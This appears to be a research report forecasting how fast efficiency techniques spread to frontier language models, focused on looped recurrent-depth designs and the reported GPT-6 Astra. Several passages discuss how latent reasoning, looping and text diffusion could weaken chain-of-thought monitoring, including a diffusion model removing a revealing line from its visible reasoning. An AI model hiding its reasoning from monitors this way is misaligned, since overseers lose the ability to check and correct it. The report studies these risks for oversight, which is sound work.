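The date by which most developers had adopted mixture of experts depends on which developers are counted. Among OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, three make a majority. DeepSeek became the third in December 2024 if the reports about GPT-4 are counted. On confirmed uses alone, the third was Meta in April 2025, if Llama 4 qualifies as a frontier model. The technique went from its first frontier use to a majority in 1.8 years on reported evidence and 1.2 years on confirmed evidence, far less time than it took to reach the frontier.

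That list reflects hindsight, since few people would have included DeepSeek in early 2023. If the list had only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a majority was using the technique by February 2024 only if the reports about GPT-4 are counted. Otherwise, Google would be the only confirmed user, because OpenAI's model card doesn't cover its flagship models.

### What carries over to looped models

If the reports about Astra are right, looping has already been used in a frontier model. The time mixture of experts took to go from first frontier use to a majority is then more relevant to looping than the six or seven slower years before. That interval also depends less on which paper is counted as the first, though it comes from a single technique and a short list of developers.

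The technical obstacles to looping seem smaller than those mixture of experts faced. A model that makes a fixed number of passes has no experts to keep equally busy, and the extra passes don't require sending tokens to experts on other chips. Z.ai also added loops to a partly trained model. Mixture of experts had to wait for new compilers, communication software and training methods, whereas looping two or three times mostly uses tools and methods developers already have.

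Looping also offers a smaller benefit than mixture of experts. The savings that SMELT found for looping are modest and disputed, whereas Fedus and colleagues found a sevenfold speed-up for mixture of experts. Developers can therefore forgo looping much more easily, which is the strongest reason not to assume that it will spread as widely.

Mixture of experts saves computation and looping reduces the number of weights to store, so a model can benefit from both, as the SMELT models do. Widespread use of mixture of experts may make looping more attractive, because developers who store hundreds of billions of weights have good reason to get more use out of each one.

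Their effects on oversight are very different. Extra experts widen a model but add little depth. A model with gpt-oss-120b's 36 layers would have nearly the same opaque serial depth with eight experts per layer as with 128. Developers had no reason to avoid mixture of experts to keep reasoning readable, so this history can't show how much concern about readability would slow a technique's adoption.

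Mixture of experts does offer a precedent for secrecy about looping. Reports that GPT-4 used mixture of experts appeared within months of its release, but OpenAI didn't confirm using it in any model until more than two years later. If a forecasting question about looping allows one extra year for disclosure, that would probably be long enough to capture reported uses. If the question required confirmation, it could stay unresolved long after most developers had adopted looping.

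## How speculative decoding and quantization spread

Speculative decoding makes a model generate text faster, and quantization stores its numbers in fewer bits. Early versions of both worked on models that had already finished training, so a developer could try one within days and drop it if it didn't work well. Developers couldn't test mixture of experts this way. Both techniques reached confirmed frontier use two to three years after the first versions that worked well on large models, compared with seven years for mixture of experts. Counting from the earliest papers, however, speculative decoding and quantization took five or six years.

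### Drafting cheaply, checking in bulk

*Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) explains that modern chips can perform hundreds of operations for every byte they read from memory, but a transformer writing one token at a time needs only a few. When a chip generates text for one user, it therefore spends most of its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. Running the model over five tokens at once takes about as long as running it over one, because a single read of the weights serves all five.

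Speculative decoding uses this spare capacity. A small draft model writes a few tokens one after another. The large model then runs once over the draft and computes the probability it assigns to each token. It accepts tokens from left to right until it rejects one, replaces that token with one it generates itself, and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts the whole draft, the same run also supplies one extra token.

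The rule for accepting tokens keeps the output faithful to the large model. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, proved that it gives every token exactly the probability it would have had without a draft. If p(x) is the large model's probability for token x and q(x) the draft model's, then

chance of accepting x = min(1, p(x) ÷ q(x))

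replacement after a rejection: drawn in proportion to max(0, p(x) − q(x))

A poor draft model wastes time, but it doesn't change the probabilities of the final output. Suppose a text calls for a film director's first name, and the large model gives "Steven" a probability of 70% and "Quentin" 30%. The draft model gives them 90% and 10%, so it proposes "Steven" too often. The large model always accepts "Quentin", but accepts "Steven" only 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or 78%, of the time. "Steven" therefore appears in 0.9 × 0.78 = 70% of cases. The rejected 20% all become "Quentin", which raises its share from 10% to 30%.

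How much time the method saves depends on the acceptance rate, α, which is 70% + 10% = 80% in this example. If the draft has n tokens and each has the same independent chance of acceptance,

expected tokens per check = (1 − αⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and n = 5, this gives (1 − 0.262) ÷ 0.2 = 3.69 tokens for each run of the large model. The large model's arithmetic per token rises by a factor of 1.63, since it processes six positions to produce 3.69 tokens. Drafting time also reduces the benefit. If one run of the draft model takes a fraction c of the large model's time, the speed-up is the expected number of tokens divided by 1 + n × c.

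Leviathan and colleagues tested this on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. On translation, a draft model with 77 million parameters had 75% of its tokens accepted and made text generation 3.4 times as fast. A draft model ten times larger had 82% accepted, but generation was only 1.7 times as fast because each draft token took more than five times as long to produce.

### From translation experiments to search results

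In *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (2018), Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit had already proposed predicting several tokens and checking them together. They added outputs to a translation model so that it could guess further ahead. Their check worked only for greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most likely token, whereas chatbots usually sample from the probabilities. The method also gained little when the original weights were frozen, producing at most 1.76 tokens per step on average. Retraining the whole model on text from another model raised this to 4.95, but the translations got slightly worse.

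Interest picked up in 2022. In March, *Speculative Decoding* (2022) described a drafting method for translation-style models and suggested that it might become a de facto standard. In November, Leviathan and colleagues published a sampling rule that exactly preserves the original model's output probabilities. This guarantee holds only up to rounding, because chips can produce slightly different numbers when they do the same calculation in a different order. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023), by Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, described much the same method, which they had found independently. It made Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, write 1.9 to 2.5 times as fast. Chinchilla scored 45.1% on a programming test without drafting and 47.0% with it, a difference probably due to chance.

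Open implementations followed quickly. By January 2024, the survey *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) compared several, including EAGLE, which drafts from the large model's own hidden states instead of using a separate model. In one set of tests on an open model with 33 billion parameters, EAGLE made generation 2.8 times as fast, while a separate draft model made it 1.8 times as fast. LMSYS's *From research to production* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open program for running models, uses a later version of EAGLE on Google's cloud. The drafting part is 2% to 5% of the large model's size, and the system generates text two to three times as fast with it.

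In December 2024 Leviathan and colleagues wrote that Google used speculative decoding in several products, including the AI Overviews in its search engine. They didn't say when Google started using it. Meta's *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) calls speculative decoding a standard method and describes running it at production scale.

DeepSeek built the drafter into DeepSeek-V3, also released in December 2024. During training, an extra module learned to predict the token after the next one. DeepSeek added the module mainly to improve the model itself, and an operator can discard it after training or use it for drafting. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports an acceptance rate of 80% to 90% in real use and a 1.8-fold speed-up. For a one-token draft, the formula reduces to 1 + α, which gives a predicted speed-up of 1.8 to 1.9.

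Built-in drafters are now common in open models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the design unchanged, and Nvidia trained the drafter in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) through every stage of training. Drafts have also improved in Nvidia's smaller models. Average acceptance length, roughly the number of tokens gained per check, rose from 3.45 in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) to 4.61 with sampled drafts in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

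These modules work from hidden states, and Nvidia's module passes its own states from one draft step to the next, which resembles latent feedback. But under the exact acceptance rule, the draft doesn't change the probability of any text. The modules therefore can't be used to hide reasoning from a reader, and turning on speculative decoding doesn't make a model harder to monitor.

Developers can still add drafting to a finished model. Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, and four days later the consultancy Thoughtworks had a drafter that made it 1.72 times as fast. Thoughtworks' *Google Released Gemma-4 Four Days Ago. We Already Made It 1.72× Faster* (2026) reports that most of the difficulty was in the software, because Gemma's unusual attention design broke the existing tools. Google released its own drafters on 5 May, and *Google Accelerates Gemma 4 by 3x with Multi-Token Prediction*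 reports that they made the model up to three times as fast.

### Rounding the weights

Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization replaces these precise numbers with a small set of whole numbers and a shared scale. Four bits allow 16 values, and a simple scheme uses the 15 from −7 to 7:

stored number = round(7 × weight ÷ largest weight, ignoring signs)

For the weights 0.42, −0.10, 0.07 and −0.70, the largest magnitude is 0.70, so the formula multiplies each weight by 10 and stores 4, −1, 1 and −7. Dividing by 10 gives 0.40, −0.10, 0.10 and −0.70, which are close to the original weights. Adding a fifth weight, an outlier of 7.00, lowers the multiplier to 1, so the first three weights all become zero.

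Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found the same problem in the hidden states of large models. Once a model has about 6.7 billion parameters, every layer contains a few positions with values up to 20 times larger than the others. Plain 8-bit rounding, which scales the largest value to 127 instead of 7, worsened the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08. The researchers brought it back to 12.45 by keeping the outlying positions, about 0.1% of the total, at 16 bits and using separate scales for different rows and columns. The method halved the memory a model needs, but it didn't make large models much faster overall and could slow small ones.

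Two months later, *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) got down to four bits by rounding only the weights. The method rounds one column of a weight table at a time, then adjusts the remaining columns to cancel as much of the error as possible. It needs only 128 short samples of text. Rounding a model with 175 billion parameters took about four hours on a single chip and raised its perplexity from 8.34 to 8.37. Ordinary rounding raised it to 10.54.

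At three bits, the perplexity was 8.68, and the model fitted on one chip instead of five and generated text 3.25 times as fast. All of the speedup came from reading less data from memory. Chips at the time couldn't multiply a 16-bit number by a 4-bit one directly, so the software had to expand each weight to 16 bits before using it.

### From 8-bit training to 4-bit models

DeepSeek also used low precision in training, doing most of DeepSeek-V3's multiplications in 8 bits, which in theory doubles their speed. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. To limit errors, DeepSeek left the router, the attention calculation and several other parts at higher precision. Its Nvidia chips kept only about 14 bits when adding up products, which could produce errors of nearly 2%, so the software moved the running totals to more precise storage after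 every 128 values.

Four-bit weights reached prominent releases in 2025. OpenAI used the MXFP4 format for the experts in its two gpt-oss models. Each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, so a weight takes 4 + 8 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits, the figure in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*. The larger model takes up 60.8 gibibytes, compared with about 218 if every weight had 16 bits.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI followed in November with Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters according to Hugging Face's *QAT* (2025). According to Kimi, Moonshot's AI service, rounding a finished reasoning model often causes a substantial drop in performance because these models write so much. Moonshot therefore used quantization-aware training, which applies the rounding during the last phase of training so that the weights can adapt to it. The model writes about twice as fast as a result.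 The rounded model scored well, but Moonshot ran every benchmark at four bits, so we can't tell from the scores how much rounding reduced its quality.

In Nvidia's results from October 2026, the 4-bit version of Nemotron 3.5 Super kept a median of 99.62% of the 16-bit version's accuracy over 36 benchmarks and served 2.43 times as much text. Developers still round only some parts of a model. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking both leave attention, the router and the token tables at higher precision. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) extends 4-bit storage to the main KV cache, which nearly halves the cache's size.

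Training a model from scratch in four bits is less mature. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) reports that a 20-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 5% more steps than in 16-bit training to reach the same quality, or 20% more without a correction for weights that keep flipping between two rounded values.

### How long adoption took

| Starting point | First confirmed frontier use | Lag in years |
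|---|---|---|
| Blockwise decoding, November 2018 | DeepSeek-V3 and Google products, December 2024 | 6.1 |
| Exact speculative decoding, November 2022 | Same | 2.1 |
| 8-bit transformers, 2019 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 5 to 6 |
| 8-bit rounding at 175 billion parameters, August 2022 | Same | 2.3 |
| 4-bit rounding at 175 billion parameters, October 2022 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 3.1 |

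The 2019 date comes from earlier work that Dettmers and colleagues cite, all of it on models with fewer than 350 million parameters. The third and fourth rows also combine two somewhat different techniques, since LLM.int8() rounds a finished model to 8 bits, while DeepSeek trained in 8 bits. Counting gpt-oss as a frontier model would shorten the four-bit lag to 2.8 years.

All these lags are probably overestimates. A company that runs a closed model has little reason to announce its number format, and speculative decoding changes the speed of the output but not the text. Google's engineers had evidently used it for some time before writing about it.

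Of the five developers used to date the spread of mixture of experts, Google, DeepSeek and Meta had confirmed using speculative decoding by August 2025. Speculative decoding thus reached a majority within 0.7 years of its first confirmed use, compared with 1.2 years for mixture of experts, though both figures partly depend on when companies chose to publish. Only OpenAI and DeepSeek count as confirmed users of 4-bit weights, and OpenAI only for its open models, so the date of majority use is unknown.

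### Does being easy to undo speed things up?

One explanation for the shorter lags is that a technique spreads faster if developers can undo it, if it preserves the model's outputs, and if existing chips support it.

| Technique | Easy to undo | Outputs preserved | Chip support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockwise decoding, 2018 | Yes, with frozen weights | Only for greedy decoding | Yes |
| Speculative decoding, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
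| 4-bit rounding, 2022 | Yes, by keeping the original weights | Nearly | Partial |
| Mixture of experts, 2017 | No | No | Poor at first |
| Recurrent depth, fixed passes | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Latent feedback | Hardly | No | Yes for writing, poor for training |

The pattern broadly fits the hypothesis, since mixture of experts did worst on all three counts and took longest. But blockwise decoding fits poorly. With frozen weights it was easy to undo, ran on ordinary chips and left greedy outputs unchanged, yet six years passed before its successors reached confirmed frontier use. It offered a small gain on translation models when few companies were paying to run very large models. Demand for faster text generation grew enormously after 2022, which alone could explain much of the difference in adoption times.

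Being able to undo a technique seems to matter mainly at the beginning, when developers are still testing whether it works. They first tried speculative decoding and quantization on finished models, where a failure wasted only a few hours or days of work. Once they knew the gains were real, they accepted versions that have to be part of training, such as built-in drafters and quantization-aware training.

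Quantization also shows that a technique can spread without keeping outputs identical. It changes every answer slightly, but developers accepted it once benchmarks showed that the loss in quality was small.

Chip support has influenced which quantization format developers choose more than whether they quantize. Moonshot picked a 4-bit format that suits Nvidia's older Hopper chips because export restrictions keep the newer Blackwell chips out of China, according to Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell*. DeepSeek chose MXFP4 for one part of its attention system because that format runs on the most hardware, although others were more accurate in its tests. It also used 4-bit experts in DeepSeek-V4 to save memory, even though current chips multiply them no faster than 8-bit ones.

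### Where recurrent depth falls

Looping with a fixed number of passes does well only on chip support, since it repeats operations that every chip already runs.

Looping is much harder to undo. A developer can't simply switch off the extra passes in a released model. Ouro, for example, collapses on competition mathematics when limited to a single pass. Developers can still try looping with fairly little extra computation. Z.ai added loops to a partly trained model for about 10% more training computation and could have kept the version without them. That is far more than the four hours GPTQ needs, but much less than training a mixture-of-experts model from scratch.

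Looping is also meant to change a model's outputs. In 2022, Leviathan and colleagues contrasted speculative decoding, which preserves outputs, with designs that vary the amount of computation per token, which change outputs and usually need a new architecture and retraining. A developer who adds loops therefore has to repeat its tests of ability and safety, including any test of whether the chain of thought is still informative. On this evidence, looping should spread more like mixture of experts than like speculative decoding, though three techniques are too few to estimate how much slower that would be.

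Speculative decoding and quantization also affect how useful looping is. Speculative decoding generates text faster, so a long chain of thought causes less delay, which weakens one reason to move reasoning into hidden states. Four-bit weights reduce the memory that looping saves, so the 1,250 gigabytes that GLM-5.4 might save with 8-bit weights would fall to 625. On the other hand, looping enlarges the cache, so a 4-bit cache reduces the extra memory that a second pass needs.

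Latent feedback has a more serious problem because it conflicts with speculative decoding. The large model can check five drafted tokens in one run only because no layer needs the top layer's result for an earlier token. With feedback, each token does need that result, so an exact check would take as many sequential steps as generating the tokens normally. Developers might avoid this by using a few parallel passes, as they do in training, but they would lose some of the speed or exactness.

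Feedback could therefore slow down a model that already relies on drafting. DeepSeek's drafter gives a speed-up of 1.8 times, while the Temporal Residual shortened solutions by at most 16%, a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The loss would be smaller on busy servers, which have less spare computing capacity for checking drafts. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes drafting as most effective when a chip handles few requests at once, although it can also help with larger batches in mixture-of-experts models.

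## Efficient designs that stalled or spread only in part

Mixture of experts, speculative decoding and quantization all reached frontier models, but most proposed designs never do.

### Retesting proposed improvements

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt 51 transformer variants in one Google codebase and compared them with a standard model of 223 million parameters. With a few exceptions, they used the same training settings and held either parameter count or computation roughly constant. They trained each model on about 34 billion tokens, then trained it further on three language tasks. They tested translation in separate runs.

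Only 15 of the 51 variants finished the main training with a lower loss than the standard model's 1.838. Five of those 15 improved on it by 0.011 or less, which may be little more than chance, since repeated short runs of the standard model varied by about 0.005. Another five were versions of a single idea, a gated feed-forward step. Most of the changes that clearly helped were minor, added parameters or computation, or came from the same codebase. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the reimplementations, and the six who replied all confirmed that they were correct.

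Some designs that did well in the test later succeeded. Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, had the lowest loss, at 1.758. Gated feed-forward steps and RMS norm, a simpler way to keep hidden states at a steady scale, also did well, and both are now standard in open models.

But a design that gave up some quality for a large reduction in computation counted as a failure. Funnel Transformer cut computation by 83% and finished with a loss of 1.918. The Universal Transformer used about four times the standard model's computation and did worse, with a loss of 2.053. Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations of it. Only two beat their first attempt, after they cut the number of steps from 16 to 2 and made the model slightly larger, and neither matched the standard transformer. Years later, the Nanbeige4.2-3B developers also chose two passes, so a technique can fail a fair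 test and still be adopted.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters and scored the results on 12 benchmarks. Six changes seemed to help, but only two still did after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. One of those two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts, which leaves one clear success out of 19. This count is probably too strict, because all seven promising changes that finished training at the larger size beat the standard model there.

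A change that does badly in a small test can also work at scale. Attention Residuals, which lets a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, lowered the average score by 6 percentage points in Tencent's test. But Moonshot built it into Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot says has frontier performance. The change may help only in very large models, or Moonshot's version may differ from Tencent's in some important way.

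### Linear attention and state-space models

Ordinary attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. Linear attention instead adds each token to a table of fixed size. If k, v and q are a token's key, value and query, the simplest version computes

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here vₜkₜᵀ is the table of products of each number in the value with each number in the key. If the key and value each contain 128 numbers, S always holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. An ordinary cache adds 256 numbers per token, so it becomes larger than S after 64 tokens and is more than 1,500 times larger after 100,000.

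State-space models also carry a fixed-size state, but take their update rule from control theory. The best known, Mamba, was published in December 2023 and learns what to write into the state and what to let fade. *CLASP* (2026) traces Mamba to a 2022 design called S4 and notes that Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, establishes a mathematical connection between state-space models and attention. The two techniques are similar enough that their adoption can be described together.

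These designs are weak at recall because a model that has compressed a long document into a table can't look up a particular token again. A good average score at predicting text can hide this problem. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen et al., 2026) lists weak recall as a known limitation of the early designs. Models built entirely from such layers also stayed small. Mamba, RWKV and a related design called Hyena all remained below 15 billion parameters, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026).

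The fix was to keep some full-attention layers. Jamba, a hybrid model from 2024, has about one for every seven Mamba layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in such hybrids, the linear layers help to build the query and the full-attention layers use it to find the right token. *CLASP* reports that hybrids did worse on deep reasoning until Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, which did well on it.

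Kimi K3 took the hybrid to frontier scale in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, an October 2025 model. Kimi K3 has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, according to Moonshot's release statement (carried by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn as *Kimi K3开放日*). This removes about three-quarters of the layers whose cache grows with the text. Moonshot estimates that all its changes together gave 2.5 times as much capability per unit of computing, but it doesn't say how much of this came from linear attention. The lag to Kimi K3 was 2.6 years from Mamba, or about four years from S4.

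Tan and colleagues classified 58 releases from 14 model families. They found no hybrids among the 6 from 2022 and 2023, 9 among the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among the 27 from the first nine months of 2026. These figures overstate the spread of linear attention, because the hybrids include models such as gpt-oss that mix full attention with attention over a short window of recent tokens. Alibaba's Qwen models moved from full attention to hybrids, while the Chinese company MiniMax went from a linear hybrid back to full attention and later added sparse attention, which looks up only selected tokens.

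This history has little direct effect on legibility. The table S carries unreadable information from token to token, but like the KV cache, it feeds only its own layer and the layers above. Because the updates are sums, a chip can combine them in pairs, so the chain of hidden steps grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

### Text diffusion

Diffusion models such as DiffusionGemma draft a block of text and revise it over several passes. In the simplest kind, every position in the block starts blank. The model predicts a word for each position, keeps the highest-confidence predictions, and predicts the rest again in the next pass. Some versions can also replace words kept in earlier passes.

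Suppose a diffusion model drafts 256 tokens together and finishes them in 16 passes. An ordinary model would need 256 passes, and each pass rereads the weights from memory. But every diffusion pass processes all 256 positions, so the total arithmetic is about 16 times as large. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes this as moving the bottleneck from memory to computation. Like speculative decoding, the method works best when a chip has spare computing capacity.

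*Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) cites a 2021 paper by Austin and colleagues that applied diffusion to discrete data such as tokens. The start-up Inception released the first commercial diffusion language model, Mercury, in 2025, with a speed of more than 1,000 tokens per second. In May of that year, Google showed an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, and gave its speed as 1,479 tokens per second, excluding an initial delay. Google released the open DiffusionGemma in 2026, but nothing public indicates that its flagship Gemini models use diffusion.

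Early text diffusion models could write only a fixed length of text, and their quality lagged behind that of ordinary models. Block diffusion got around the length limit by finishing one block of text before starting the next. Nvidia has since trained diffusion models with up to 35 billion parameters and reports two to eight times the output of comparable ordinary models at similar quality.

Inception released Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* gives the model's speed as 1,068 tokens per second, four to eight times that of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and describes it as more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury. Customers may get lower speeds. Google's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) estimated from response times that the earlier Mercury 2 ran at 489 tokens per second, about half the speed Inception advertises for its newer models.

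Text diffusion is in real use, but five years after the Austin paper, no developer has released a frontier model known to use it. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports that dozens of companies run Mercury 2 in production for search, voice and coding. But Luna and Haiku are the cheap, fast models in their families, and Hiner's *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (2026) places Mercury 3 level with low- and mid-tier models.

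If one did, its reasoning would be harder to follow in a way that opaque serial depth doesn't measure. In an ordinary chain of thought, each step can depend only on what comes before it, so the text records the order in which the model wrote it. A diffusion model can settle on a conclusion early and fill in the argument afterwards. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) lists built-in error correction among the method's building blocks, and a model can also use that ability to remove a revealing line. A monitor would have to read the intermediate drafts as well as the final text, and the drafts are partly finished blocks rather than steps in an argument. However, they still consist of words, and DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4 in Engels and colleagues' tests.

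### Early exit

Early-exit methods use the fact that a model may not need every layer to predict an easy token. They check the prediction at an intermediate layer and skip the remaining layers if it already looks settled. Researchers have proposed versions for language models since at least 2020. *River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) estimates that a small Llama model could run 3.3 times as fast on school mathematics, with 6% lower accuracy, if it chose perfectly when to stop and stopping early had no side effects.

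The main side effect of early exit is a gap in the KV cache. If a token leaves a 28-layer model after layer 10, it has no keys or values for layers 11 to 28, and a later token that runs through every layer will need them. Computing the missing entries later uses up much of the saving, while approximating or ignoring them makes the output worse. *SkipDecode* (2023) avoided the gap by never letting a token use more layers than the ones before it, but this prevents the model from spending more computation on a hard token late in the text. Early exit also complicates batching, because tokens that a chip is processing together may exit at different layers.

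Shen and Zou fill the gap by sending tokens that exit early through 4-bit copies of the remaining layers. This made generation 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast. However, the copies are only about 2.4 times as fast as the originals, and every token still passes through either the original or the copy of every layer. Much of the gain therefore comes from quantization, which a developer could apply to the whole model instead.

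Newer models also seem to have fewer layers that can be skipped. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several models with an ideal exit rule that could compare each layer's prediction with the final one. When accuracy was allowed to fall by up to about five percentage points, the rule skipped 0% to 7.3% of layers. Llama 2 could skip 4.7% on a test of general knowledge, and Llama 3 only 0.2%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the highest figure, however, so the decline isn't universal. Shen and Zou's estimate is much more optimistic, partly because they used specially trained exit layers, while Wei and colleagues tested models as released.

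Early exit has survived mostly as part of other techniques. Some speculative decoders use a model's lower layers to draft tokens. Looped models may give early exit a larger role because every pass uses the same weights. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) notes that a chip can then process tokens at different depths in one batch. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) also describes closing the gap in the cache by letting all passes share one slot per token. This may require special training, and sharing the cache can lengthen the hidden chain of computation. Early exit on its own reduces hidden computation, but in a looped model it could make variable depth practical and move developers from level 1 to level 2.

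### What share reaches the frontier?

The answer depends mostly on which techniques count as promising. Narang and colleagues' 51 variants reduce to about 26 distinct ideas when similar ones are grouped, and the 15 that beat the standard model reduce to eight. At least three ideas have been used in frontier models: gated feed-forward steps, RMS norm and mixture of experts.

| What counts as promising | Ideas | Reached frontier use | Share |
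|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers proposed it and Narang and colleagues retested it | About 26 | 3 | 12% |
| It also beat the standard model in the retest | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| It is a well-known efficiency technique with years of follow-up work | 6 | 4 | 67% |

The six well-known techniques are mixture of experts, speculative decoding, quantization, linear attention (including state-space models), text diffusion and early exit. The share of these that succeeded is too high to use as a base rate, because people remember techniques that succeeded. That share also includes linear attention, although it spread only in hybrids. If linear attention isn't counted as a success, the share falls to 50%.

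If other researchers have reproduced a design's gains, one in three is a reasonable starting estimate of its chance of wide adoption. This estimate is very uncertain. Three successes out of eight would give a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 76% if the eight were a random sample, and the uncertainty is larger because they weren't.

The denominator is the weakest part of the estimate because nobody has a full list of proposed techniques, and companies rarely publish the ones they tried and dropped. Counting every published modification would probably lower the share to a few percent. Some successes may also be missing, since a closed model could use early exit without anyone outside the company knowing. Other techniques fail at first and are adopted later. If the reports about Astra are right, the Universal Transformer's central idea moves from the failures to the successes, which raises the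 first share from 12% to 15%. Latent feedback has no confirmed frontier use yet, so the base rate matters more for forecasting its adoption than for forecasting looping's.

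## Recurrent depth from 2018 to GPT-6 Astra

Recurrent depth saw no notable use in large language models for about seven years. By the end of November 2026, Boss Zhipin, Thinking Machines Lab, Z.ai and, according to one news report, OpenAI had released models that use it.

### A slow start and a quick revival

Dehghani and colleagues published the first paper on recurrent depth, which introduced the Universal Transformer, in July 2018. The model did badly when Narang and colleagues retested it three years later. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* dates academic work on looped transformers only from 2023, so a forecaster who searched only for "looped transformers" would date the start of the research five years too late.

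The revival of recurrent depth began in February 2025 with Geiping and colleagues' 3.5-billion-parameter model, apparently the first looped language model with more than a billion parameters. Mixture-of-Recursions followed in July and Ouro in October. Researchers built all three mainly to study the technique. In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, Raschka writes that Nanbeige4.2-3B, from July 2026, is the first notable open-weight model he knows of to adopt looping. The 20-billion-parameter Loopie appeared the same month.

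It isn't clear why developers became interested when they did. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that reinforcement learning now takes enough of the training budget to make recurrent designs worthwhile, though that would explain interest in latent feedback better than interest in looping. The post also considers whether training many agents together favours looping, but finds no clear reason why it would. A simpler explanation is that developers now earn money from models that solve long problems in mathematics and code, where extra passes help most, whereas few people paid for this in 2018.

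### One anonymous source

The Information published its report on 1 September 2026, two days before the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its source for the claim was one anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main passages, which describe a model that improves its answers by processing the same text several times, and link the technique to Geiping and colleagues' paper. The Information reported worries inside OpenAI and elsewhere about developers who might "adopt and supercharge" the technique, but didn't present the loss of visible reasoning as necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself.

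Pachocki responded about four hours later that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him to Pachocki's post. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, wrote that he would neither confirm nor deny the report. He argued that publishing a frontier model's technical methods helps competitors catch up, so it should require an extraordinary public interest.

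Two other OpenAI researchers came closer to a denial. Micah Carroll said it was false that OpenAI was using "neuralese", the informal name for reasoning in hidden states instead of words. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that no frontier developer had yet trained a frontier-scale recurrent model, and that the day one did would be among the darkest of the current AI era. Taken literally, his post contradicts The Information's reporting. But people often use "recurrent" for models that pass hidden states from token to token, and Korbak may have meant only those. If so, his post is evidence against latent feedback in Astra but doesn't rule out limited looping.

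Looping should still be described as "reported". Mowshowitz and Kahn both write as if OpenAI had acknowledged it, but the statements they quote don't. Kahn also writes that Pachocki promised more details of Astra's architecture, but in the full post Pachocki promises only to explain why chain-of-thought monitoring is getting harder. Forecasters therefore shouldn't count on an architectural disclosure to settle the question.

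### What the depth statement establishes

If Pachocki's figure refers to the computation behind each token, it rules out the most alarming possibility, that Astra makes dozens of passes through a full-sized stack of layers. It also suggests that Astra isn't unusually deep for its time. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of ordinary transformers grows 22% a year, which would have doubled it in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra (1.22³·⁵ ≈ 2.0).

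The statement gives only a rough idea of the number of passes. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's layer count, so suppose for illustration that it has 100 layers. Astra's tokens could then pass through up to 200 layers. The number of loops this allows depends on how many separate layers Astra has and which of them repeat.

| Separate layers in Astra, if GPT-4 had 100 | Most passes if every layer repeats | Most passes if only the middle half repeats |
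|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 4 | 7 |

*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four passes, assuming that a looped model would have somewhat fewer separate layers than GPT-4 but at least half as many. The first row, an ordinary transformer with no loops, fits the statement equally well. The seven passes in the last row would put Astra at level 2. Level 1 is therefore a reasonable guess, supported by reports that OpenAI limited the technique, but the statement doesn't prove it.

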